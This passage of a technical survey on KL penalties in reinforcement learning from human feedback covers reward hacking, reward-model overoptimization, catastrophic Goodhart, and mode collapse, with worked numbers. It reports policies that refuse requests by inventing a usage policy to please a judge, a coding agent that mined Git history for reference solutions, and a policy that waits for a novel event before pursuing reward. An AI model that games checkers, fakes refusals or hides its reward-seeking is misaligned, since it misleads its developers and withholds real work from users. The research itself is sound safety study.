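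Some developers also update the reference model during training instead of keeping it fixed. ProRL, a 2025 recipe for long reinforcement learning runs by Liu and colleagues, uses k2 in the loss and periodically resets the reference model. They credit the resets with solving the performance problem that has led other teams to drop the penalty, and the penalty with preventing overfitting and keeping long runs stable. Shah and colleagues note that regular resets can close the gap between training with and without a penalty.

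The formula for λ shows what resets do to the coefficient. With κ = 10 and β = 0.5, the three arrangements give:

| Penalty measured from | Effective β after 20 updates | Effective β after 100 updates | Share of C after 100 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous policy only | 0.50 | 0.10 | more than 99.9% |
| Previous policy and fixed reference | 0.80 | 0.50 | 25% |
| Previous policy and a reference reset every 20 updates | 0.80 | 0.16 | 98% |

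After 100 updates, the run with resets is much closer to the run without a fixed reference than to the run that kept the reference fixed. The run with resets has a written coefficient of 0.5 throughout, but its penalty limits only how far the policy moves between one reset and the next.

If the reward changes between steps, the policy after n steps is proportional to π0 · exp((r_1 + … + r_n)/β). An error that persists through 25 steps is therefore counted 25 times, while errors that are independent from step to step partly cancel, so their sum grows only about fivefold. For developers who use the penalty to guard against reward errors, retraining the reward model between steps can reduce this accumulation by making errors less persistent, which a small step size can't do.

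## Reward hacking

Even if training optimizes the written objective exactly, the policy may exploit errors in the proxy reward, so that the proxy reward rises while the true reward stays flat or falls. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this exploitation as the reason for the KL penalty. The penalty might lead to a better policy than unpenalized training ever reaches, or it might only stop the policy at an earlier point on the path that unpenalized training would follow. Most experiments on language models support the second possibility.

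### Gold and proxy rewards

Tracking the true reward during training would require constant human judgement. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this by replacing people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They optimized a policy against each proxy and used the gold model only to measure the result.

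The proxy reward kept rising, but the gold reward rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fit the gold reward:

best-of-N sampling: gold = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gold = d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. For reinforcement learning, the gold reward peaks at log d = a/b − 1 and returns to its starting value at log d = a/b, where the distance d is e times as large as at the peak and the divergence is about 7.4 times as large. For best-of-N, the gold reward returns to its starting value at four times the divergence at the peak. Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-N formula after seeing results for N up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results for N up to 60,000, or about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails near the start, where its slope is infinite.

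Larger proxies had a smaller b, so gold reward fell later. Training the proxy on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less gold reward than one with 1.2 billion, but policy size had little effect on the divergence at which gold reward peaked.

The formula also gives an estimate of how much retraining the reward model helps. Suppose developers retrain it k times at equal intervals, a and b stay the same, and the distances d add up. Each stage then covers a distance of d/k, and the total is

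gold = d · (a − b · log d + b · log k)

With four stages, the peak would be four times as high and occur at 16 times the divergence. The assumptions can't hold for arbitrarily many stages, because each stage would become too short for the formula to apply.

### The early-stopping result

All these reinforcement learning runs had β = 0. In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues varied β. A larger β made the run settle at a smaller divergence from the starting policy, but the gold reward there was the same as for an unpenalized run at that divergence. The penalty therefore had the same effect on the gold reward as early stopping.

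The KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence from the reference policy but did not raise the gold reward, so the gap between the two widened. Developers who saw only the proxy score would have overestimated the penalized policy more than the unpenalized one.

This partly agrees with the theory. In the idealized training that Tan and Hong analysed, penalized and unpenalized runs pass through the same tilted distributions, and β only determines where the penalized run ends. A penalty is more convenient than early stopping because the run settles on its own, so nobody has to choose when to stop it. But it settles where the true reward peaks only if β is right, and finding the right β requires some measure of the true reward.

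Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings developers choose before a run. PPO's own limit on each update seemed to cause less over-optimization than an explicit KL penalty, but they could not explain why.

### Why the true reward turns down

The calculus that gave the frontier's exchange rate also shows when loosening the penalty starts to do harm. Let V(y) be the true reward and λ = 1/β. The same steps, applied to the average of V instead of r, give

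dE[V]/dλ = Σ π*(y) · V(y) · (r(y) − E[r]) = Cov(V, r)

Lowering β raises the true reward as long as the proxy and true rewards are positively correlated among the policy's current responses. The correlation may be strong under the reference policy but disappear as β falls, because the policy's responses change.

In the insurance discussion's example with three outputs, the first is the best and the rare third one is the worst, but the proxy scores the third highest. Under the reference, the correlation between proxy and quality is 0.82, which would look reassuring in any test of the reward model. The ideal policies are as follows:

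| β | KL(π*‖π0), nats | Average proxy reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 0 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.04 | 1.09 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| 0.02 | 3.05 | 0.63 | 0.47 |

At first, the policy mainly replaces the second output with the first, which improves actual quality. Once the second output has nearly disappeared, the policy is left to choose between the first and third, which the proxy ranks in the wrong order. The covariance reaches zero near β = 0.09, where quality peaks. A penalty of that size prevents the drop in quality, while a penalty less than half that size leaves the policy worse than the reference.

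### Later tests with language models

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it shows the same pattern of overoptimization. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize posts, using DPO, IPO and the related method SLiC, each at seven values of β. GPT-4 judged the summaries. As divergence increased, the win rate rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, with the win rate in place of the gold reward, fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in the divergence, but a quadratic in the square root of the divergence fitted about as well.

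Runs with a small β often performed best after only a quarter of a pass through the data, then got worse as the divergence grew. IPO was less prone to this, and the largest IPO model showed little or no decline. Training loss and accuracy on held-out comparisons were almost no help in identifying the checkpoint that wrote the best summaries.

Rafailov and colleagues measured how well a response's length alone predicted the change in its log probability, and found that length explained more of the change in smaller models and in models with a tighter KL constraint. They suggest that a model with little capacity or a small divergence budget relies more on simple features. If so, a large β reduces the total change, but simple features such as length account for a larger share of it.

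A 2025 experiment shows that a KL penalty can be too strong. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* used a gold reward model to judge summaries written by a one-billion-parameter policy. Standard PPO with a KL penalty won 59.6% of comparisons with the reference summaries. Moving the penalty's reference policy to the current policy partway through training, with no change to the reward model, raised this to 67.5%. Correcting the reward model as well raised it to 71.7%. Each figure comes from a single run.

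The gain from moving the reference alone fits poorly with the insurance reading, under which the reference should move only after the reward model has improved. The original penalty had probably stopped the policy before gold reward peaked. Tuning β improved gold reward, but the full method still achieved a higher gold reward at the same divergence. So β determined where the policy ended up on the curve of gold reward against divergence, and a better reward model raised that curve.

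Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the gold-model design with much stronger models. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and the proxies were smaller judges trained on its scores. Policies trained with judges that scored without reasoning first showed the familiar pattern, in which the proxy score rose and the gold score eventually fell. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient between 0.001 and 0.1 made little difference to the hacking. Even 0.1 is weak for GRPO's normalized rewards, so the experiment provides little evidence about stronger penalties.

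Policies trained with judges that reasoned before scoring got high gold scores, but many of their responses were worthless. They learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that it supposedly violated, and declare the refusal appropriate. Both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 scored these responses highly, and a policy with 8 billion parameters won around 90% of creative writing comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The gold model had itself become a hacked proxy, which is a risk in every experiment of this design, including the original one. A rising gold score shows that the policy satisfies a stronger judge, but people may still disagree with that judge.

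### Light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors

How much a KL penalty can protect against reward hacking depends on how often extreme errors occur. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) distinguishes between light-tailed and heavy-tailed distributions, where the tail is a distribution's rare extreme values. As a value grows more extreme, its probability falls at least exponentially in a light-tailed distribution, such as a bell curve, but more slowly than any exponential in a heavy-tailed one.

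Write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, r = V + Δr, and suppose that V and Δr are independent under the reference. The weight in the tilted distribution then splits into two factors:

exp(r/β) = exp(V/β) · exp(Δr/β)

One factor reweights only the true reward and the other only the error, so the two remain independent under π* and their covariance is zero. That leaves Cov(V, r) = Var(V), which is positive unless all responses are equally good. With light tails, every reduction in β therefore raises the average true reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that if V has no upper limit, its average grows without limit as β approaches zero. Some of the divergence still goes toward increasing the error. If V and Δr are normally distributed with equal variance, half the gain in proxy reward is a gain in true reward.

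The result is very different for heavy tails. Suppose the reference produces a response with a proxy reward above t with probability 1/t³. Now construct a policy that behaves like the reference, except that it gives such responses a share q of the time. Its divergence is roughly

KL ≈ q · log(q · t³)

With t = 1,000 and q = 1%, the average proxy reward rises by at least about 10, at a divergence of 0.15 nats. With t = 1,000,000 and q = 0.001%, the rise is just as large, and the divergence is 0.0003 nats. If the reward followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a rise of 10 would require a divergence of 50 nats. If the extreme scores are errors, nearly all responses are as good as before, and the average true reward barely changes. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

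This is also the case in which the insurance guarantee fails completely. Its correction depends on the average of exp(Δr/β) under the reference, which is at least as large as the contribution from errors above any chosen size s:

Σ π0(y) · exp(Δr(y)/β) ≥ exp(s/β) · P(Δr > s)

For a heavy-tailed error, the right-hand side grows without limit as s increases, for any β, because the exponential grows faster than the probability falls. The correction is therefore infinite, and no coefficient can offset the error. If the proxy reward is itself heavy-tailed, Z is also infinite, so the penalized objective has no maximum and the tilted distribution doesn't exist.

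The infinite case cannot arise if the reward has an upper bound, or if response length is limited, since the model can then produce only finitely many texts. Kwa and colleagues accept both points but consider a distribution effectively heavy-tailed if it behaves like a heavy-tailed one up to sufficiently large values. Clipping rewards can also cause errors. For example, a stock-trading agent would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one if both were clipped to the same reward. The low-divergence policies in the proof are only one family among many good solutions to the penalized objective, and training would not necessarily find them.

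To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores of the Llama texts were close to a bell curve, as were the smaller model's scores of random tokens. Starling's scores of random tokens did not clearly show which case applied.

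Sampling rarely finds extreme rewards, so the paper also reports a search for high-scoring token sequences, using a method designed for attacks on language models. The best sequence had a reward of about 2.2, but its log probability under the chat model was about −1,340. A policy that produced this text 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of more than 13 nats from the chat model and gain less than 0.03 in reward, so it would be useless as a hack under a KL penalty. The search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts, but the result is still reasonable evidence that these reward models are light-tailed.

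Independent, light-tailed errors can't cause a decline, so the fall in Gao and colleagues' gold reward needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues think that errors and true reward are dependent, so that the responses with the largest errors also tend to be bad. Gao and colleagues similarly suggest that if longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and a policy can then write answers so long that they become worse. The covariance between the error and V is then negative and larger in magnitude than Var(V). Ordinary reward hacking can therefore still occur when errors are light-tailed, even though light tails rule out unlimited proxy reward at almost no divergence.

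### A reference that imitates people

How well a KL penalty protects against reward hacking also depends on the reference policy. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model trained to imitate trustworthy people is a poor reference for a capable optimizer, even if those people would never misbehave. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1% because its training data can't rule the action out. A policy identical to the imitator would incur no penalty, even though its KL divergence from the people's behavior is infinite because it sometimes takes an action they never take.

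Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which predicts behaviour by combining many hypotheses about the people it imitates. If one hypothesis has weight w, the imitator assigns any sequence of actions at least w times the probability that the hypothesis assigns it. A policy that follows the hypothesis exactly therefore has a KL divergence of at most log(1/w) nats from the imitator, however many actions it takes. For a weight of one in a million, the bound is 13.8 nats.

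Past data cannot count against the hypothesis that people behave normally until some event that has never happened, and from then on do whatever maximizes the reward. So far, it has predicted the same behaviour as the normal hypothesis. In the theorem, a hypothesis's weight depends on the length of the shortest program that expresses it. Each additional bit halves the weight, which adds 0.69 nats to the divergence bound. "Maximize the reward" is a short instruction, so the weight is not very small if the event is also simple to describe. A policy can therefore wait for such an event and then pursue reward at a modest total divergence. More training data hardly helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

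They tested part of this argument with Mixtral, an open-weight language model, playing both a teacher and a student. They used reinforcement learning to train the teacher to make the student's replies sound positive, as scored by a small sentiment model. Ordinary penalties with a fixed coefficient were hard to tune because they either prevented learning or became insignificant once the policy found a high-reward strategy. The researchers therefore built a policy whose divergence from the original model over a whole conversation could not exceed a set limit.

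With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the divergence came from the first few silent turns, after which the original model also assigned high probability to silence. With 10 nats, the teacher stayed silent only some of the time. GPT-3.5 preferred the original teacher in 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat policy and in 85% with the 10-nat policy. Longer conversations with the same total budget had at least as large a share of empty turns, so a policy's behaviour can change lastingly even when its average divergence per token is low.

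The experiment shows that a policy can use a small divergence budget to switch to a simple, unwelcome pattern, in this case silence. Silence is far from catastrophic, and the experiment doesn't show an unprecedented event triggering the switch. The theorem assumes an idealized imitator that no one can compute, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that current models are too weak to test it directly. I think the argument is most relevant to agents with long tasks, because their total divergence can be large even when each step looks normal.

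The proposed remedy is a more cautious reference policy. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that considers every sufficiently plausible hypothesis about how the people it imitates behave, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses assigns to it. The remaining probability is the chance that it asks a person for help. If the true hypothesis is among those considered, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the people would. A policy's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the people, so limiting the first also limits the second. No one yet knows how to approximate this imitator with a neural network, and it needs people available to answer its questions.

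### Chi-squared penalties on visited states

Heavy-tailed errors and uncertain imitators both allow reward hacking because the KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of how much more likely the policy makes a rare response. Chi-squared preference optimization adds a chi-squared divergence to DPO, which grows in direct proportion to that increase.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns this into a guarantee. If σ is the standard deviation of the error under the reference, then for any policy

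E_π[Δr] − E_π0[Δr] ≤ σ · √χ²(π‖π0)

The guarantee needs only a finite variance, not a finite exponential average, so it covers some heavy-tailed errors that no KL penalty can. In the example with a tail of 1/t³, the policy's chi-squared divergence rises from about 100,000 at t = 1,000 to about 100 million at t = 1,000,000, while its KL divergence falls.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a penalty from this kind of bound. They call a reward a correlated proxy if its correlation ρ with the true reward is positive under the reference policy, and they define reward hacking as optimizing such a proxy and ending up with less true reward than the reference. Their theorem gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. Maximizing that bound amounts to maximizing

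E[r] − σ_r · √(1 − ρ²) · √χ²

where σ_r is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the reference. The coefficient thus follows from how good the proxy is, as the insurance reading recommends, and it is zero for a perfect proxy. In the example with three outputs, it is about 0.053. The best policy then gives the first output 92% of the time and the third 8%, for an average true quality of 0.86. The best KL penalty reached only 0.82, because it left more of the second output in place and raised the third output slightly more.

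Laidlaw and colleagues also change the penalty to compare how often the trained policy and the reference reach each situation, whereas RLHF compares the actions they would take in the same situation. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at every step stays close to the reference in its actions, but the patient's glucose gradually moves far outside the healthy range. Their method trains a second network to tell the two policies' situations apart and uses its output to estimate the divergence.

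They tested this in five environments. The numbers are the true rewards, so higher is better, and each penalty has the coefficient that gave it the highest true reward:

| Environment | Reference | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
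| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

The ordinary KL penalty prevented severe losses in every environment. In traffic control, for example, the unpenalized policy learned to block motorway on-ramps, and the penalized one did not, even though blocking them raised the average speed. But in the pandemic and glucose simulators, the KL penalty left the policy no better than the reference. The main advantage there came from penalizing visited states. In the pandemic simulator, a KL penalty on states alone did better than either version of the chi-squared penalty on states.

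For a language model that writes a single response, the two kinds of comparison are equivalent, so only the choice of divergence matters. The gold reward was only 0.13 higher with chi-squared than with KL, which is less than the variation between KL runs. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the distinction to matter more for agents that hold long conversations or use tools.

Their test also makes every penalty look better than it would in practice, because choosing the best coefficient requires the true reward. Developers would have to estimate the correlation from a sample of human judgements. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) argues more generally that any such penalty needs either a good reference or a good proxy. If both are poor, a strong penalty keeps the policy poor and a weak one lets it exploit the proxy. Changing the divergence does not solve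 this. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) keeps the definition of a correlated proxy and builds a robust-optimization method on it.

### Checkers and coding agents

Reward hacking can still occur when a program checks the answers, because many checkers accept some wrong ones. For example, a coding agent may pass the visible tests without solving the task. If every accepted answer gets a reward of 1, the odds of a correct answer versus a wrongly accepted one stay the same as under the reference policy. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, point out that the share of hacks among accepted answers to a problem is therefore the same at every β.

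Suppose a reference policy solves a problem 10% of the time and passes the check by a hack 1% of the time. At β = 0.23, the ideal policy solves it about 82% of the time and hacks it 8% of the time. As β approaches zero, these figures approach 91% and 9%. The true success rate rises as β falls, so the ideal policy shows no decline of the kind that Gao and colleagues measured. But the penalty does not favor solutions over hacks. If the reference never solves a problem correctly but hacks it once in 1,000 attempts, the ideal policy hacks it 7% of the time at β = 0.23 and almost always at β = 0.001, a value that several reasoning projects have tried. A penalty strong enough to suppress the hack would equally suppress a correct solution that was just as rare.

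Actual training can change the share of hacks, because all problems share the same parameters. Li and colleagues trained a transformer with about 100,000 parameters on 64 multiplication problems without a KL penalty. The checker also accepted one wrong answer for each problem. Before training, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. When each wrong answer was accepted for only one problem, training reduced this share to 2.5%, because training on the other problems made the model avoid that answer. When the same wrong answer was accepted for every problem, the share averaged 16%, with runs ranging from 2% to 56%. Tripling the learning rate raised the average to roughly 73%. Li and colleagues also tried adding a KL penalty in this setting and concluded that it is "not a free defense".

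In larger coding projects, developers have often blocked hacks directly. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), a report on training agents with reinforcement learning, describes a coding agent that searched a project's Git history, its record of past changes, for the commit containing the reference solution. The developers closed such leaks, partly by blocking network access except to approved services. Unlike a KL penalty, closing a leak makes the hack impossible for any policy and doesn't hold back legitimate solutions. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proposes a penalty on large gradients as another defence.

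Repairing a checker also requires choosing which errors to fix. In Li and colleagues' experiments, repairs that removed the same number of errors led to true accuracies up to 38 percentage points apart. The more useful repairs stopped the checker from accepting wrong answers that the model already tended to give on many problems.

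## Mode collapse

Mode collapse occurs when a policy concentrates on a few responses even though many others are as good. It can happen even when the reward contains no errors to exploit. For example, a model might tell the same joke whenever someone asks for one, or try the same failing method on a hard proof 200 times. Some researchers credit the KL penalty with preventing mode collapse, while others argue that collapse is optimal under the penalized objective.

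Korbak and colleagues take the first view, because the penalty makes the target a whole distribution instead of a single text. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives a short proof of a similar claim. If the reference policy gives every response some probability, then so does the tilted distribution, because exp(r/β) is never zero. The paper concludes that a policy trained with the penalty can't collapse to a single response or to a distribution that gives only a few responses nonzero probability. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) conclude nearly the opposite in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They find that under common settings the ideal solution is itself concentrated, so even perfect training would produce a collapsed policy.

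The mathematics is correct on both sides, because full support only rules out probabilities of exactly zero. At β = 0.2, the ideal policy for A, B and C still has full support, even though it gives C 94% of the time and A 0.4%. Language models also have full support without any penalty, since the function that turns their output scores into probabilities never returns zero. The proof therefore guarantees very little, and whether a good response ever appears in a realistic number of samples depends on β, the rewards and the reference policy.

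### Reward gaps and reference odds

The odds of one response over another equal the reference odds times exp(reward gap/β). GX-Chen and colleagues derive two kinds of collapse from this formula.

One cause of mode collapse is small differences in reward. If two responses are equally likely under the reference and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001 the higher-scoring one is e^100, or about 2.7 × 10^43, times as likely under the ideal policy. A learned reward model almost never gives two good responses the same score, and a gap of 0.1 may be noise, but the ideal policy would still practically never give the lower-scoring response. Replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus of the same strength would give the same ratio.

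A larger β avoids this but makes worse responses more likely. Keeping the odds at 2 to 1 for a reward gap of 0.1 requires a β of about 0.14. With that β, a reward gap of 1 reduces the worse response's odds by a factor of 2^10, or about 1,000. If the reference policy gives such bad responses 1,000 times as often as good ones, about half of the ideal policy's responses are still bad.

The other kind of collapse occurs when rewards are equal, as they are for correct answers to a problem that a program checks. Suppose answers B and C are correct and earn a reward of 1, A is wrong and earns 0, and the reference policy gives B nine times as often as C. Lowering β toward 0 drives the probability of A toward 0, but B remains nine times as likely as C. Similarly, if a correct proof by an unusual method is a million times rarer than the standard proof under the reference, it stays a million times rarer.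 Better exploration can't change this, because the target policy itself has the same ratio.

When two good responses differ in both reward and reference probability, β mostly determines which one dominates. GX-Chen and colleagues simulated a case with rewards of 0.75 and 1, in which the lower-reward response was about 6.7 times as likely under the reference. The formula predicts equal probabilities at β = 0.13, and in the simulation the dominant response switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

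The same exponential effect amplifies disagreement between people. Suppose 60% of labelers prefer one response and 40% prefer another, and the reference policy gives both equally often. The Bradley–Terry reward gap is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. At β = 1, the ideal policy gives the majority's choice 60% of the time, matching the vote. At β = 0.1 it does so 98% of the time, and at β = 0.01 the minority's choice practically disappears. This happens even with a perfectly accurate reward model. If the penalty is seen as insurance against reward model errors, such accuracy would justify a small β, but anyone who wants the policy to reflect the range of opinion needs a large one.

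### Changing the target

GX-Chen and colleagues propose to change the rewards so that all good responses become equally likely. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), counts a response as good if its reward reaches a threshold. It then picks an anchor z, the good response with the highest probability under the reference, and gives every good response y the reward

r̄(y) = r(z) + β · log[π0(z) / π0(y)]

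Responses below the threshold keep their old rewards. In the tilted distribution, the weight of a good response becomes

π0(y) · exp(r̄(y)/β) = π0(z) · exp(r(z)/β)

which is the same for all of them. In the example with B and C both correct, B is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1. At β = 0.1, C's reward rises to 1.22, and the ideal policy gives each about half the time. The changes can be tiny. At β = 0.001, a correct answer a million times rarer than the anchor gets a bonus of only 0.014.

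In the simplest test, a model with 3 billion parameters got a reward of 1 for outputting either 1 or 2 in the right format. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one of the runs collapsed onto a single number, across a range of coefficients. With MARA, many runs gave both numbers about equally often and earned the same reward. This shows that the correction works, but it doesn't show that the original target caused the collapse. Because both numbers earned the same reward, the original target kept the reference's odds between them. Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which was more likely under the reference, but giving only 1 matches the target only if the reference almost never gave 2. The runs that settled on 2 can't have reached the target, since it favored 1.

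GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter chat model on a learned preference reward and tested it on creative questions. RLOO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others in its group.

| Training | Training reward | Reward from a second model | Variety of word sequences | Variety of meaning | Distinct kinds of answer |
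|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.50 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.51 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.54 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.57 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

Whether ordinary training reduces diversity depends on the measure. Variety of meaning fell by about 12%, but variety of word sequences rose, and the number of distinct kinds of answer changed by less than its standard error of about 0.25. MARA had the highest number of distinct answers but didn't restore the variety of meaning. Other evidence on preference training is less ambiguous. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) cites several studies, including one from 2023 by Robert Kirk and colleagues, that report repetitive responses and convergence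 on a narrow range of styles or meanings.

MARA's drawback is that the reference no longer affects which good responses the policy gives. Above the threshold, the corrected reward is a constant minus β log π(y), so the KL penalty becomes an entropy bonus. A response may be rare under the reference because it is original, but it may also be badly written or a hack that the checker wrongly accepts. Under the ordinary penalty, a hack that is ten times rarer than a real solution stays ten times rarer, whereas MARA makes the two equally likely. Developers who use the penalty to guard against reward errors therefore lose that protection among high-reward responses, where they need it most.

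### Forward KL as a penalty

GX-Chen and colleagues show that switching the penalty from reverse to forward KL from the reference, without changing the reward, doesn't help by itself, even though textbooks describe reverse KL as mode-seeking and forward KL as mass-covering. The optimal policy under a forward KL penalty, which GRPO's loss approximates, also multiplies each reference probability by a factor that depends only on the reward. Two correct answers with equal rewards therefore keep their reference odds, as they do under reverse KL.

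The textbook description applies when the policy can't match the target, as in the Bayesian reading's example of a network that couldn't cleanly combine two styles of answer. If the policy can represent any distribution, minimizing either divergence makes it match the target. GX-Chen and colleagues treat large language models as flexible in this sense, so they look for the cause of collapse in the target.

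### The filtered model

Dymetman and his co-authors instead defend the target. With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones, as β falls to zero the tilted distribution approaches the filtered model, which is the reference policy conditioned on giving a correct answer.

Dymetman illustrates this with five responses, of which only the first three are correct. The reference policy gives the five responses probabilities of 10%, 22%, 18%, 25% and 25%. The filtered model keeps only the correct responses and divides their probabilities by their total of 50%, which gives 20%, 44% and 36%. At β = 0.2, the tilted distribution is already correct 99.3% of the time and gives the correct responses almost exactly these probabilities.

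Among all policies that are always correct, the filtered model has the smallest KL divergence from the reference, log(1/A), where A is the reference's success rate. These policies all have the same average reward, so even a tiny KL penalty favours the filtered model over the others.

The filtered model can still be collapsed by the standard of GX-Chen and colleagues, who call a solution multimodal only if every high-reward response has a high probability. The filtered model keeps the reference's preference for common answers, but that preference can't explain why a trained model would lose variety that the reference had. With rewards of 1 and 0, the ideal policy gives every correct answer at least as much probability as the reference does, at any β. Its chance of solving a problem at least once in k tries is therefore never lower than the reference's, for any k. If training under the penalty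 lowers that chance on the training problems, it has not reached the ideal policy.

### Policies that can't represent the target

Dymetman explains such losses by arguing that a real network may be unable to represent the filtered model. For some simple checkers, no model that generates text token by token can match the filtered model exactly, and maximizing J then means choosing among imperfect policies. The table compares four policies for the five responses.

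| Policy | Probabilities | Success rate | J at β = 0.1 | J at β = 0.05 | J at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered model | 20%, 44%, 36%, 0, 0 | 100% | 0.931 | 0.965 | 0.993 |
| Near copy of it | 18.6%, 40.9%, 33.5%, 2.8%, 4.2% | 93% | 0.886 | 0.908 | 0.926 |
| Concentrated | 5%, 5%, 88%, 1%, 1% | 98% | 0.858 | 0.919 | 0.968 |
| First response only | 100%, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 100% | 0.770 | 0.885 | 0.977 |

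The filtered model has the highest J in every column. If the network can represent only the other three policies, the best one is the near copy at β = 0.1, the concentrated policy at β = 0.05, and giving the first response every time at β = 0.01. As β shrinks, a few percentage points of accuracy outweigh any amount of lost variety. A network can learn to repeat one correct answer much more easily than it can learn to reproduce the right mixture of all of them.

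Dymetman tested this in a model small enough for exact calculation. The model generates three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence is correct if the first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 sequences are correct, and the reference produces one of them about 35% of the time. The trained policy chooses the last token based only on the middle one, so it can't take the first into account. At β = 0.2, it produced 000, 111 or 222 in 97% of cases, since repeating the previous token guarantees that the first and last match. At β = 0.1, it produced 000 alone in 97% of cases. The pattern held for eight randomly generated references.

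The handicap doesn't account for the whole collapse. A policy that always begins and ends with 0 but varies the middle token is also always correct, and the handicapped network can represent it. This policy produces 000, 010 and 020 in their reference proportions, so it is closer to the reference than a policy that produces only 000, and its J is higher at every positive β. Training that ends with a single sequence has therefore not found the best available policy. The difference in J is proportional to β, so at small β the penalty does little to correct the collapse.

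Dymetman found further evidence for this after removing the limit that had kept the network from representing the filtered model exactly. Training from the reference still collapsed at small β, but starting from a solution for a moderate β reduced the collapse substantially.

### Training toward the filtered model

If the filtered model is a good target, developers could train toward it directly, but not with reverse KL. The filtered model gives wrong answers a probability of zero, so a policy that gives one even once in a million tries has an infinite reverse KL from it. Forward KL from the filtered model to the policy is finite, and it becomes large when the policy drops a correct answer. This use of forward KL differs from the penalty that GX-Chen and colleagues examined, which measures distance from the reference.

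Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, used a family of divergences that runs from forward KL at α = 0 to reverse KL at α = 1. Up to a constant factor and a cap of 10, their method rewards an answer by

(p(y)/π(y))^(1−α) − 1

where p is the filtered model. When α is small, a correct answer that has become too rare earns a large reward, and one that has become too common earns little. When α is close to 1, the exponent is close to zero, so all correct answers earn nearly the same reward, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

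A 7-billion-parameter model was trained on 10,000 problems to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can verify every step. The test set had 200 problems, and the table shows the share solved on one try and within 256 tries. The last column shows how varied the lemmas and earlier theorems in the proofs were, measured as entropy in nats.

| Training | One try | 256 tries | Variety of premises |
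|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference) | 55.3% | 86.5% | 4.14 |
| GRPO, β = 0 | 70.0% | 81.0% | 2.60 |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% | 3.94 |
| Toward the filtered model, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% | 3.87 |
| Toward the filtered model, α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% | 3.47 |
| Toward the filtered model, α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 2.54 |

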